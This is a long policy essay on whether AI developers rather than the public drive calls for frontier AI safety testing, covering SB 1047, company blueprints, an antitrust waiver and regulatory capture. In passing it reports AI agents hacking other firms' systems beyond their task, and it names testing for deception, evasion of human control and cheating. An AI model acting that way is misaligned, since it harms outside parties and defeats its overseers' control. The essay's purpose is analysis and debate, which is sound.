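# Who Wants AI Safety Regulation, and Why: The Claim That Industry Rather Than the Public Drives Calls for Safety Testing

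## The argument and what it claims

Since 2023, politicians, researchers and AI companies in the United States have proposed safety testing regimes, which are rules that would require developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, with consequences for a model that fails. Some of the most prominent advocates run the companies that would have to comply. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block the training or release of a model. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry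 steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

Many critics share the suspicion. Companies seldom ask for new rules, so when they ask for rules about dangers that lie mostly in the future, it is fair to wonder what the rules are for. Stated as an argument, the suspicion has four premises, and evidence can support or undermine each one.

### Frontier models, safety tests, EPA and OSHA

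A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The proposals that Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made by July 2026 would all cover only this small class, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Because the definition is relative, lawmakers need a numerical threshold to apply it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, required both that amount of computing and a training cost of more than $100 million. By early 2025, according to the law review note *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), Anthropic had trained a model with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars, so a model could soon have passed the computing threshold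 but cost too little to be covered by the law.

There are several ways to test such a model. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model do something harmful. In a capability evaluation, they measure how well it performs a dangerous task. For example, they might give one group of novices the model and another group only a web search, set both the same problem in handling a pathogen, and compare the results. Other tests put the model in a staged situation, such as a job with an opportunity to cheat, and record what it does. One developer's 2023 policy statement, reproduced in AI Impacts (2023), says the company already did red-teaming and measured dangerous capabilities voluntarily, and published this work in a document called a System Card. Biden's order listed the abilities that worried the government most: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,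 powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception.

A regime also sets consequences. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes those terms and calls the bill a bad joke. A transparency law is a weaker statute that requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but does not let the state block anything.

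The two agencies in the comparison are older. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), opened in 1970, sets and enforces limits on pollution, such as what a factory may release into a river. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), opened in 1971, sets workplace standards, such as those for machine guards and asbestos in the air, and its inspectors can fine employers.

### Four premises and a conclusion

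No single author seems to make the whole argument. It is an assembly from several, and in full it runs:

1. AI developers are the main source of calls for safety testing.
2. The public is not asking for it.
3. The risks are hypothetical: people predict them from reasoning or from tests, but they have not happened.
4. Safety rules that worked, such as those of EPA and OSHA, answered documented harm, meaning injury, death or loss that had happened and that someone had recorded and traced to a cause.

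Therefore the purpose of an AI safety regime is open to doubt.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, comes closest to stating the full argument in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023), written in the week of Biden's order. He argues that incumbent companies influenced the order to their own benefit and that it tries to prevent problems nobody has encountered yet. He thinks government used to treat computing differently: "We regulated problems we knew about not inventions we hoped to not have." He does not discuss what the public wants or use EPA or OSHA as his model.

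Several writers hold some version of the claim about developers. Sinofsky wrote in *Regulatory Capture* (2023) that a company saying "regulate us now" ought to raise questions. Gregory Lyakhov makes the same point in The Patriot Post's *Why Are AI Companies Begging Washington to Regulate Them?* (2026), though he allows that some of the companies' concern may be genuine. Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), broadens "industry" to include donors who own shares in Anthropic and also fund safety groups, so many nominally independent campaigners count as industry too. But showing that industry is a vocal source of calls for regulation doesn't show that it is the main one. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that senators as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley were pressing for action on AI in the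 same week as the chief executives.

The claim about the public is harder to attribute to anyone in its plain form. Sacks accepts that Americans distrust AI but thinks wealthy donors manufactured that distrust, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. The article also cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped the organisations concerned and calls them a top-down movement with no grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of the safety movement, makes roughly a different claim in the same article, that people worry about cheating, bias and jobs but not about the catastrophes that frontier testing addresses. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which favours more regulation, suggests that an organised public "might be the missing half" of the effort. For now, the only evidence against these claims is anecdotal.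 Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes a congresswoman's coffee morning in suburban New Jersey at which neighbours asked her about self-improving machines taking over the world.

The critics agree that the risks are hypothetical, but they mean different things by it. Sinofsky argued that AI had no products on the market and therefore no problems on the market. He was writing about 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, applies the word only to existential risk, and its *Rules for Robots* adds that such risks "warrant consideration" because the stakes are so high. There is also a dispute about what should count as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as observed harm, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*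 (2025) warns that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether.

The comparison with EPA and OSHA is the part of the argument that the fewest people make. Sinofsky and some participants in online debate express the general idea that product rules follow experience of harm, but free-market writers do not usually offer the two agencies as models of success. CEI cites William Reilly, a former head of EPA, for his phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a complaint about rules that come before anyone understands the problem. People who want AI rules make the pollution comparison more readily. Warren (2026), the Massachusetts senator, argues that since companies may not dump chemicals in the water and hope for the best, Congress should do more about frontier models. Harm from pollutants also could not always be established by counting deaths. *What if AI systems are the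 forever chemicals of our time?* notes that EPA and OSHA drew wildly different estimates of risk from the same studies.

The two premises about who is asking for the rules concern motive. If they are true and the other two are false, the public may still need the rules, whatever the companies hope to gain. The two premises about harm concern timing, and they would count against a testing regime even if no company had asked for one. The conclusion uses "purpose" to cover both motive and timing, which makes the argument seem more tightly reasoned than it is.

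### Two camps

Free-market critics fear that safety rules will protect the leading companies, because an audit or a licence costs about the same for any company and is therefore a far greater burden on a small one. John Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, gives the example of drones. Federal rules require operators to keep their drones within sight unless they obtain a waiver, and Amazon and Alphabet can afford to seek approval more easily than a startup can. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes a similar case against licensing and favors standards that develop from experience. One reply is that a rule limited to frontier models would not affect most startups. Sacks does not seem to accept that the burden would stay limited to those models, since he objects that Amodei's plan fails for the many small custom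 models that businesses use. The strength of his objection depends on where the threshold is set and whether it changes.

Chisholm accepts some regulation. He points out that fraud, negligence and civil-rights law already apply to AI. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada negligent over a refund policy its chatbot had invented. He also allows for precautionary rules, which lawmakers adopt before the harm is proved or has occurred, provided they name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to the danger. Some advocates of testing would say they can meet those conditions.

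The other camp consists of critics of the technology industry, who do not object to regulating it. The linguist Emily Bender (2024), in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, argues that people who fear AI and people who sell it share the assumption that the technology is immensely powerful. Her main example is a *TIME* article about a report commissioned by the US government from Jeremie and Edouard Harris. The report recommended outlawing training above some level of computing power and warned of two dangers, weapons and loss of control. Bender replies that the first requires a chatbot to be much more useful to an attacker than a web search or a library, and that the second assumes language models are about to "combust into consciousness". She says the report leaves out harms that are already happening: the taking of creative work, the exploitation of workers who clean up a model's output, and the pollution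 of information people rely on.

Part of this argument is now out of date. Barrett, a critic of the companies, mentions a July 2026 episode in which AI agents that OpenAI had created hacked into another firm's systems, and an Anthropic report on criminals and state-sponsored groups using its models to design bombs and pathogens. The Harris report, as *TIME* quoted it, also raised concerns about systems that outmanoeuvre their makers, which requires ability rather than consciousness. Her complaint about neglected harms still stands, because it does not depend on any of these points.

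Others who make this argument focus more on law than on hype. Barrett calls the chief executives' apocalyptic talk "a misdirection play". Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), sees the industry as trying to escape existing statutes. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not design. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), an academic paper, draws on Tim Wu's work on file-sharing networks, whose developers wrote code to get round copyright law. It asks whether technologies that companies present as safety measures can also be used to get round the law.

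The camps share some objections but disagree about the remedy. Sinofsky and Bender, who would agree on little else, both object to computing thresholds that fall just beyond what the leading companies have built. Chisholm would rely on existing law until experience reveals a gap, while Bender wants policymakers to focus on the harms she lists. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether there should be fewer rules or different ones.

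### Where a proposal comes from and whether it is good

The argument conflates the questions of who raised an issue, who shaped the rule, and whether the rule is good. Answering one does not settle the others. After a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* in 1838 left about 150 people dead or missing, public outcry helped push Congress to require inspections. The harm was well documented, and no company had to ask for the law. But according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, the act required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe without defining "safe", and the disasters continued.

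Whether a testing rule is good doesn't depend on who proposes it. It depends on things such as whether the test catches a dangerous model, how often it stops a harmless one, what it costs and who pays. Adelstein says of the movement's donors that their agreeing a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". The point holds in the other direction too. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks the insiders who sound the alarm are sincere, but that their sincerity gives nobody else a reason to believe them. Judging arguments by who makes them would also discredit much of the opposition, if done evenly. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders are also promoting the case against safety rules.

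The source of a call for regulation can still be evidence about the danger. Suppose a company would gain from a testing rule because the rule burdens its rivals more. It has the same reason to ask for the rule whether or not the danger is real. Because its request is about equally probable in either case, the request gives an outsider almost no evidence about the danger. This is a reason to set the company's word aside and look for evidence elsewhere, which is much weaker than a reason to reject the rule. If the rule would plainly hurt the company, its request deserves more weight.

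Academic researchers have less at stake in regulation than AI companies do. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or higher. They could all be wrong, but a plan to shut out startups does not explain their opinions. It is not always possible to sort people by interest, though. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper on testing, was written by people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Harvard, the University of Toronto and the Brookings Institution.

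Knowing a company's interest helps most in judging the details of a rule. Of the many possible testing regimes, the one a company prefers may show where to look for defects. Erickson observes that Amodei's September 2026 essay asks for audits but leaves out product liability, which would grow with the harm a product does and so would cost Anthropic more. Sinofsky suspects that the companies supplied the 10^26 threshold because it would not disturb their plans, but admits that he is guessing. Researchers can check such guesses against drafts and lobbying records, which sometimes show pressure in the opposite direction. An early version of California's bill also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. Political pressure had removed that clause by the summer of 2024, and the bill that reached Newsom covered fewer models than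 its sponsors had first proposed.

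## Who has called for AI safety testing, and for what

The claim that developers are "the main source" of calls for testing could mean that they asked for it before anyone else did, or that they write most of the proposals lawmakers now consider. Dated documents support the first claim much less than the second.

### Calls up to 2023

Legal scholars proposed tests for AI when OpenAI was a few months old and Anthropic did not yet exist. In 2016 Matthew Scherer suggested that a federal agency certify AI systems as safe and that developers who sought certification be rewarded with limited liability. A year later Andrew Tutt proposed an agency to vet the riskiest algorithms, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a drug before its maker can sell it.

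Governments were the next to call for testing. On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would require suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to show that a product met set requirements before they sold it, though in most cases they would do the checking themselves. From March 2022, China's internet regulator required services able to sway public opinion to register their recommendation algorithms and assess their security. In April 2023 it published draft rules that would require a security assessment before a company offered a chatbot or image generator to the public. The regulator was largely concerned with political content.

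Neither government was focused mainly on frontier models. The European draft sorted systems by their use, and legislators added duties for the largest general-purpose models later. Calls aimed at frontier models came in the spring of 2023. In March, before Congress heard from the companies, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also called for new regulators and a system of auditing and certification. Its signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, who was starting his own AI company.

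The hearing most often cited as the industry asking for regulation took place two months later, on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that an agency should license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and be able to take the licence away. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself, and audits by outside experts. Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and persistent critic of OpenAI, also wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for drugs, and an agency able to recall a product. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the other company on the panel, asked for less regulation than either of them. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone.

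Suspicion followed within days, when The Economist published *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* on 27 May 2023. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had a more specific complaint. She noticed that OpenAI always limited its requests to rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. Altman's licensing plan fits her description.

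In July 2023 the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, written by company and university authors, called for safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were building, and a means of enforcement, which might include licences. In Senate testimony the same month, Amodei asked that new models pass a battery of safety tests before release, including some run by third parties and government security experts. He compared the models to cars and aeroplanes.

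### The proposals of June 2026

Three years later the companies began to publish detailed plans. OpenAI released a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines it provision by provision. On 10 June Anthropic published a framework alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Amodei. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a further plan in September. The three plans differ most on whether anyone could stop a release.

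| Proposal | Who would test | For which risks | Who could block a release | What else the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | A federal office before release; private auditors every year | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; self-improving AI | Nobody | Preemption of state laws on the same risks |
| Amodei, June 2026 | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises | Cyberattack; biological weapons; loss of control; automated research that speeds up the other three | The government | Tighter chip export controls; faster approval of drugs developed with AI |
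| Amodei, September 2026 | Outside evaluators working inside each company | Misaligned models, unsafe training processes and broken safety commitments | Nobody at first; evaluators check and report | An antitrust waiver so that companies can agree on pace |

Amodei's June plan would apply to models above a threshold of computing power. He bases the tester on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. If an outside assessment showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Amodei would confine this power to his four risk areas and add safeguards against political favouritism, a reasonable worry when officials could take a company's main product off the market. Developers would also have to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and report serious incidents promptly. The plan would give the regulator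 much more discretion over what counts as "unacceptable" than the numerical thresholds in Anthropic's October draft bill would.

Amodei gives two reasons why Anthropic had until then pressed only for transparency laws. First, in 2023 and 2024 the company believed that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or act destructively on its own, but it could not tell what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Amodei says Anthropic has met this problem in its own voluntary safety policy: when the list of requirements is fixed, those that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. Disclosure would provide the evidence for a better-targeted law later. Second, most policymakers saw AI as another consumer app, and transparency seemed to be all that was possible.

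These explanations are hard to reconcile, since one implies that a testing law was premature and the other only that it could not be passed. Neither fits his Senate testimony of July 2023, when he asked for mandatory tests before release and made the same comparison with aeroplanes. Anthropic seems to have moved from calling for testing to calling for transparency and back again. Amodei returned to testing when, by his own account, policymakers were unusually open to acting. Asking for a testing rule then would have been risky if he did not want one, though a critic could still call the change opportunistic.

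He writes that the evidence has changed, above all with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a threat frontier systems could pose to computer security. He calls the risks "clearly here", which by his own account is true of cyberattack. But two of his four areas are still forecasts, since he writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind".

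The June essay contains no request for preemption or an antitrust waiver. Amodei gives public-interest reasons for the other two requests in the table. He wants export controls to keep powerful AI from autocracies, and quicker drug approval because he fears that regulators will not cope with a flood of new treatments. Both measures would also benefit Anthropic, because export controls hold back Chinese competitors and quicker approval makes AI more valuable to drug companies.

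OpenAI's blueprint would leave the government with less power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not stop the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. OpenAI also wants Congress to copy the main requirements of the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal law and override the states.

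Khan worries most that Congress could preempt state law before a federal replacement works, leaving a period with no working rule at either level. California's law is already in force, and Congress can preempt state law the day an act takes effect, but there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. She also points out that CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies it was testing. With only about five frontier laboratories to assess, she thinks a government-run service could be quicker and more independent than the new market of private assessors OpenAI envisions.

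Khan's other criticism, similar to West's in 2023, is that OpenAI confines "safety" to catastrophic risks, which leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. She grants that the narrow definition is defensible, since catastrophes are the worst outcomes, but says it is also convenient, because the omitted harms drive most AI regulation and cost a company with products on sale the most in compliance. OpenAI says it does not want to lock today's industry structure into law. Khan replies that the evaluations and audits would still impose a cost on any startup about to reach the frontier, and that nobody can tell how large that cost is until someone defines the threshold and says who pays.

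### From testing to a slower pace

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body led by the United States. Axios reported that by then he, Altman and Amodei all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release, instead of having the industry report on itself as it had before. The Trump administration publicly opposed anything resembling an FDA for AI, but officials privately admitted that they could not stay out entirely. Fears about cyberattacks had led them to improvise controls twice that summer, first over models from Anthropic and then over models from OpenAI.

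In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for tests and also wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. He was worried because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He did not ask anyone to stop training. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He still thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had.

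Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. A team from a group such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have the same ongoing access to each company as an employee, so that it could inspect the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the institutions they oversee. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In the harder steps that follow, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

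OpenAI also wanted a say in who sets the tests, and on 21 September it called for international technical standards under American leadership (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Altman has compared the body he proposes to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A commentary from the Economic Security Project welcomes the idea because it might move power out of a politicised Washington, but concedes that Altman runs one of the companies the body would oversee.

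Talks that month about an industry testing body raised the same difficulty. One model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under government-approved rules. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the AI industry already has the beginnings of such a body in the Frontier Model Forum, which every major laboratory except Musk's xAI had joined. But the Forum lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations is more doubtful about the comparison. Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but people still worry that the public members' own conflicts of interest can pull the board away from public priorities. An AI testing body would also have early access to every frontier model, making it one of the world's most attractive targets for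 spies.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

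*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. This counts against the idea that the calls are for show, because a company that wanted only the appearance of oversight could have stopped short of proposing legislation. Anthropic may still expect to gain from binding rules, since a voluntary accord cannot hold back a competitor who ignores it.

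### The antitrust waiver

The request for permission to coordinate has attracted the most hostility. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could treat an agreement to improve products more slowly much like an agreement to limit output. Amodei argues for an antitrust waiver on the grounds that each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but none does because a company that slows alone loses customers to the others.

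Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google that same month, alleging that the companies had already made an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and American courts do not infer one merely because rivals behaved alike. An essay followed by a public promise to match it would be an unusual conspiracy, but the offence doesn't require secrecy. Altman promised to match access for evaluators, which by itself doesn't limit anyone's output. That may help the defendants, although it may hurt them that both men had said AI development needs to slow down, as reported in ABC News' *AI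 rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

The waiver has critics aligned with both parties. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", and Erickson's column, which also ran in The Patriot Post, likens it to permission to form a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way. A general slowdown would tend to preserve developers' current positions. Amodei comes close to saying this when he writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

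Some of this disagreement comes from using one word for two permissions, one to share safety information and one to agree on pace. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026 would create a narrow exemption for laboratories that share information about threats, which seems unlikely to harm anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who works for none of the companies, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* that letting laboratories talk to each other and test each other's models was the easiest useful first step. An agreement on pace, however, would restrict what customers can buy, and it may be unnecessary. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, and a limit on pace that Congress imposed on everyone would need no waiver. The case for letting the companies agree privately therefore depends on Congress being too slow,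 which Amodei believes it is.

### Ordinary law or a special regime

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum that AI companies keep asking to replace general laws with ones made for their industry. Her examples are their requests for a regulator that deals only with AI, preemption of state law, and immunity from the law against collusion. She offers three reasons. First, the companies grew out of an internet business that Section 230, a 1996 statute, had shielded from ordinary negligence and product-liability suits for three decades. Second, their staff know a lot about forecasting risks and little about law. Third, exemption from existing law could be worth trillions of dollars, and a new regulator is easier to control than an old one.

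Her alternative relies on financial incentives. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to avoid causing it, and investors have a reason not to fund it. Securities law also requires a company selling shares to disclose serious risks, and she thinks investors who read that a product might destroy civilisation won't invest. She cites liability suits that made cars safer and suits over missing drug warnings that revealed risks regulators had overlooked. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring cases, so an industry that captured the federal regulator could still be sued. She would also add new safety laws.

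The point about many enforcers is good and applies directly to OpenAI's request for preemption. The point about investors has less support. Amodei has warned of catastrophe in public for years, yet Anthropic was approaching a valuation of $1 trillion before its listing, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*. Teachout could answer that investors are calm because liability is too weak, which is why she wants to strengthen it. But even strong liability is less of a deterrent for the disasters that frontier testing is supposed to prevent, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

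Her description also doesn't fit every proposal. OpenAI's blueprint includes liability for severe harms, with no general exemption (a "blanket safe harbour") for companies that follow the rules. Khan thinks this liability could give the rest of the plan its force, but OpenAI states only the principle and leaves Congress to make it work. People with no stake in the industry also want a specialised regulator. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) blames Congress for letting large technology companies go unregulated for decades and relying on laws written for other purposes, and calls for a new expert agency.

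Timothy Noah and Tom Wheeler object less to a special regime than to who would design or run it. Noah considers the companies' plans regulatory capture, but he also calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, so his suspicion leads him to want a better law. Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, rejects reliance on the companies' own promises. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he says the problem is how to ensure that laboratories make decisions in the public interest. He has not always wanted to exclude the companies. In a 2024 Brookings article, he and Blair Levin argued that companies owe the public a duty of care, an old common-law obligation to anticipate and reduce harm, and that government should oversee safety standards more than dictate practices.

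The record of voluntary promises supports Wheeler. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, says that within the past two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no outside standard stopped them. If so, that is an argument for binding tests.

Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026. He wrote that libertarians in Silicon Valley think all regulation slows things down and ends in capture, while people elsewhere see it as a curb on corporate power. He called both views too simple because a rule's effect depends on its contents, and added that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other rich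 incumbents. If a rule applies only above a computing threshold, Amodei's description is accurate for companies well below the frontier, which would be exempt, while the magazine's is more plausible for a company about to cross the threshold.

### Calls from outside the industry since 2025

Independent proposals continued to appear while the companies wrote theirs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a plan to regulate large AI developers as companies, arguing that this would work better than rules for particular models or uses. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, jointly asked Congress to require independent experts, under government oversight, to audit developers' safety claims. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that outside evaluation would also help insurers, who cannot price catastrophic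 AI risks while the only assessments come from the companies selling the models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that even the Trump administration revived government review of new models before release, a Biden-era idea that its own officials had mocked.

Some outsiders ask for things that the companies' June plans did not offer. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents happened during research and testing, before the models' release. A mandatory pre-release test would have come too late. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee how laboratories run their experiments. Amodei's embedded evaluators address part of this problem, but in September he offered them as one company's commitment and asked governments to make the others follow.

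The record does not support the claim that developers asked for safety testing first, but there is a stronger case that they now write much of what Congress considers. OpenAI's blueprint was among the first comprehensive plans from any frontier developer, Anthropic has promised substantial money to support its own, and both companies define safety in ways that leave out many of the harms their critics care about. Some critics also treat independent advocates as speaking for the industry. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a polemical newsletter article, presents the request from Ball and Buchanan as a campaign to sell regulatory capture on Anthropic's behalf, and treats their call for audits as evidence of this. Agreeing with Anthropic is weak evidence of working for it. If it were accepted as proof, anyone who asked for testing would count as industry, and the claim that industry drives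 calls for testing would be impossible to refute.

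## How AI companies have acted when bills came up

Endorsing regulation in general commits a company to little, but a bill with a hearing date forces it to take a position. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in three states considered four bills on frontier AI safety, and Congress considered whether states could regulate AI at all. The industry was divided, but most of it resisted regulation. Anthropic backed three of the four state bills only after legislators had softened them. OpenAI opposed the first and supported the last, while trade groups that include Google and Meta fought the bills throughout.

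### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft and promote it. According to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI. None of them develops AI models.

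The mid-2024 version of the bill would have created a full safety testing regime. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. They would also have needed the ability to shut the model down and, from 2028, a certificate from an outside auditor. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen these requirements.

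At that stage, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the bill's registered supporters and opponents, and no leading AI developer appeared under its own name on either side. Safety groups, some small AI companies and a large trade union council supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

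The large companies then wrote their own letters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta told lawmakers the bill would deter innovation and discourage developers from releasing models openly, and that Google predicted California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter with Y Combinator, a startup investor, warning that the bill's vague language could kill the state's technology industry.

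In a letter on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they raise national security questions. This was consistent with Altman's request to the Senate fifteen months earlier for a federal licensing agency. But none of the three bills in Congress that OpenAI said it supported would have required developers to get a license or test anything. The bills would have backed a federal AI safety institute, provided shared computing for research and paid for AI education.

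Some current and former staff of leading AI companies disagreed with their employers and signed a statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Musk's xAI supported California's bill.

Anthropic's conduct is the most revealing because it put its demands in writing. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood and objected above all to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a developer over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. It proposed relying on deterrence instead. Developers would publish a safety plan, the state would not dictate its contents, and a company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it. Anthropic also described such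 catastrophes as "still hypothetical", using the same word as the critics.

Wiener amended the bill three weeks later. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes, many of which match Anthropic's requests. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the penalty of perjury and a rule on uniform pricing. The state could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. The bill still required cloud providers to identify large customers, and it gained binding rules for auditors, which Anthropic disliked. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, but that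 it was not certain.

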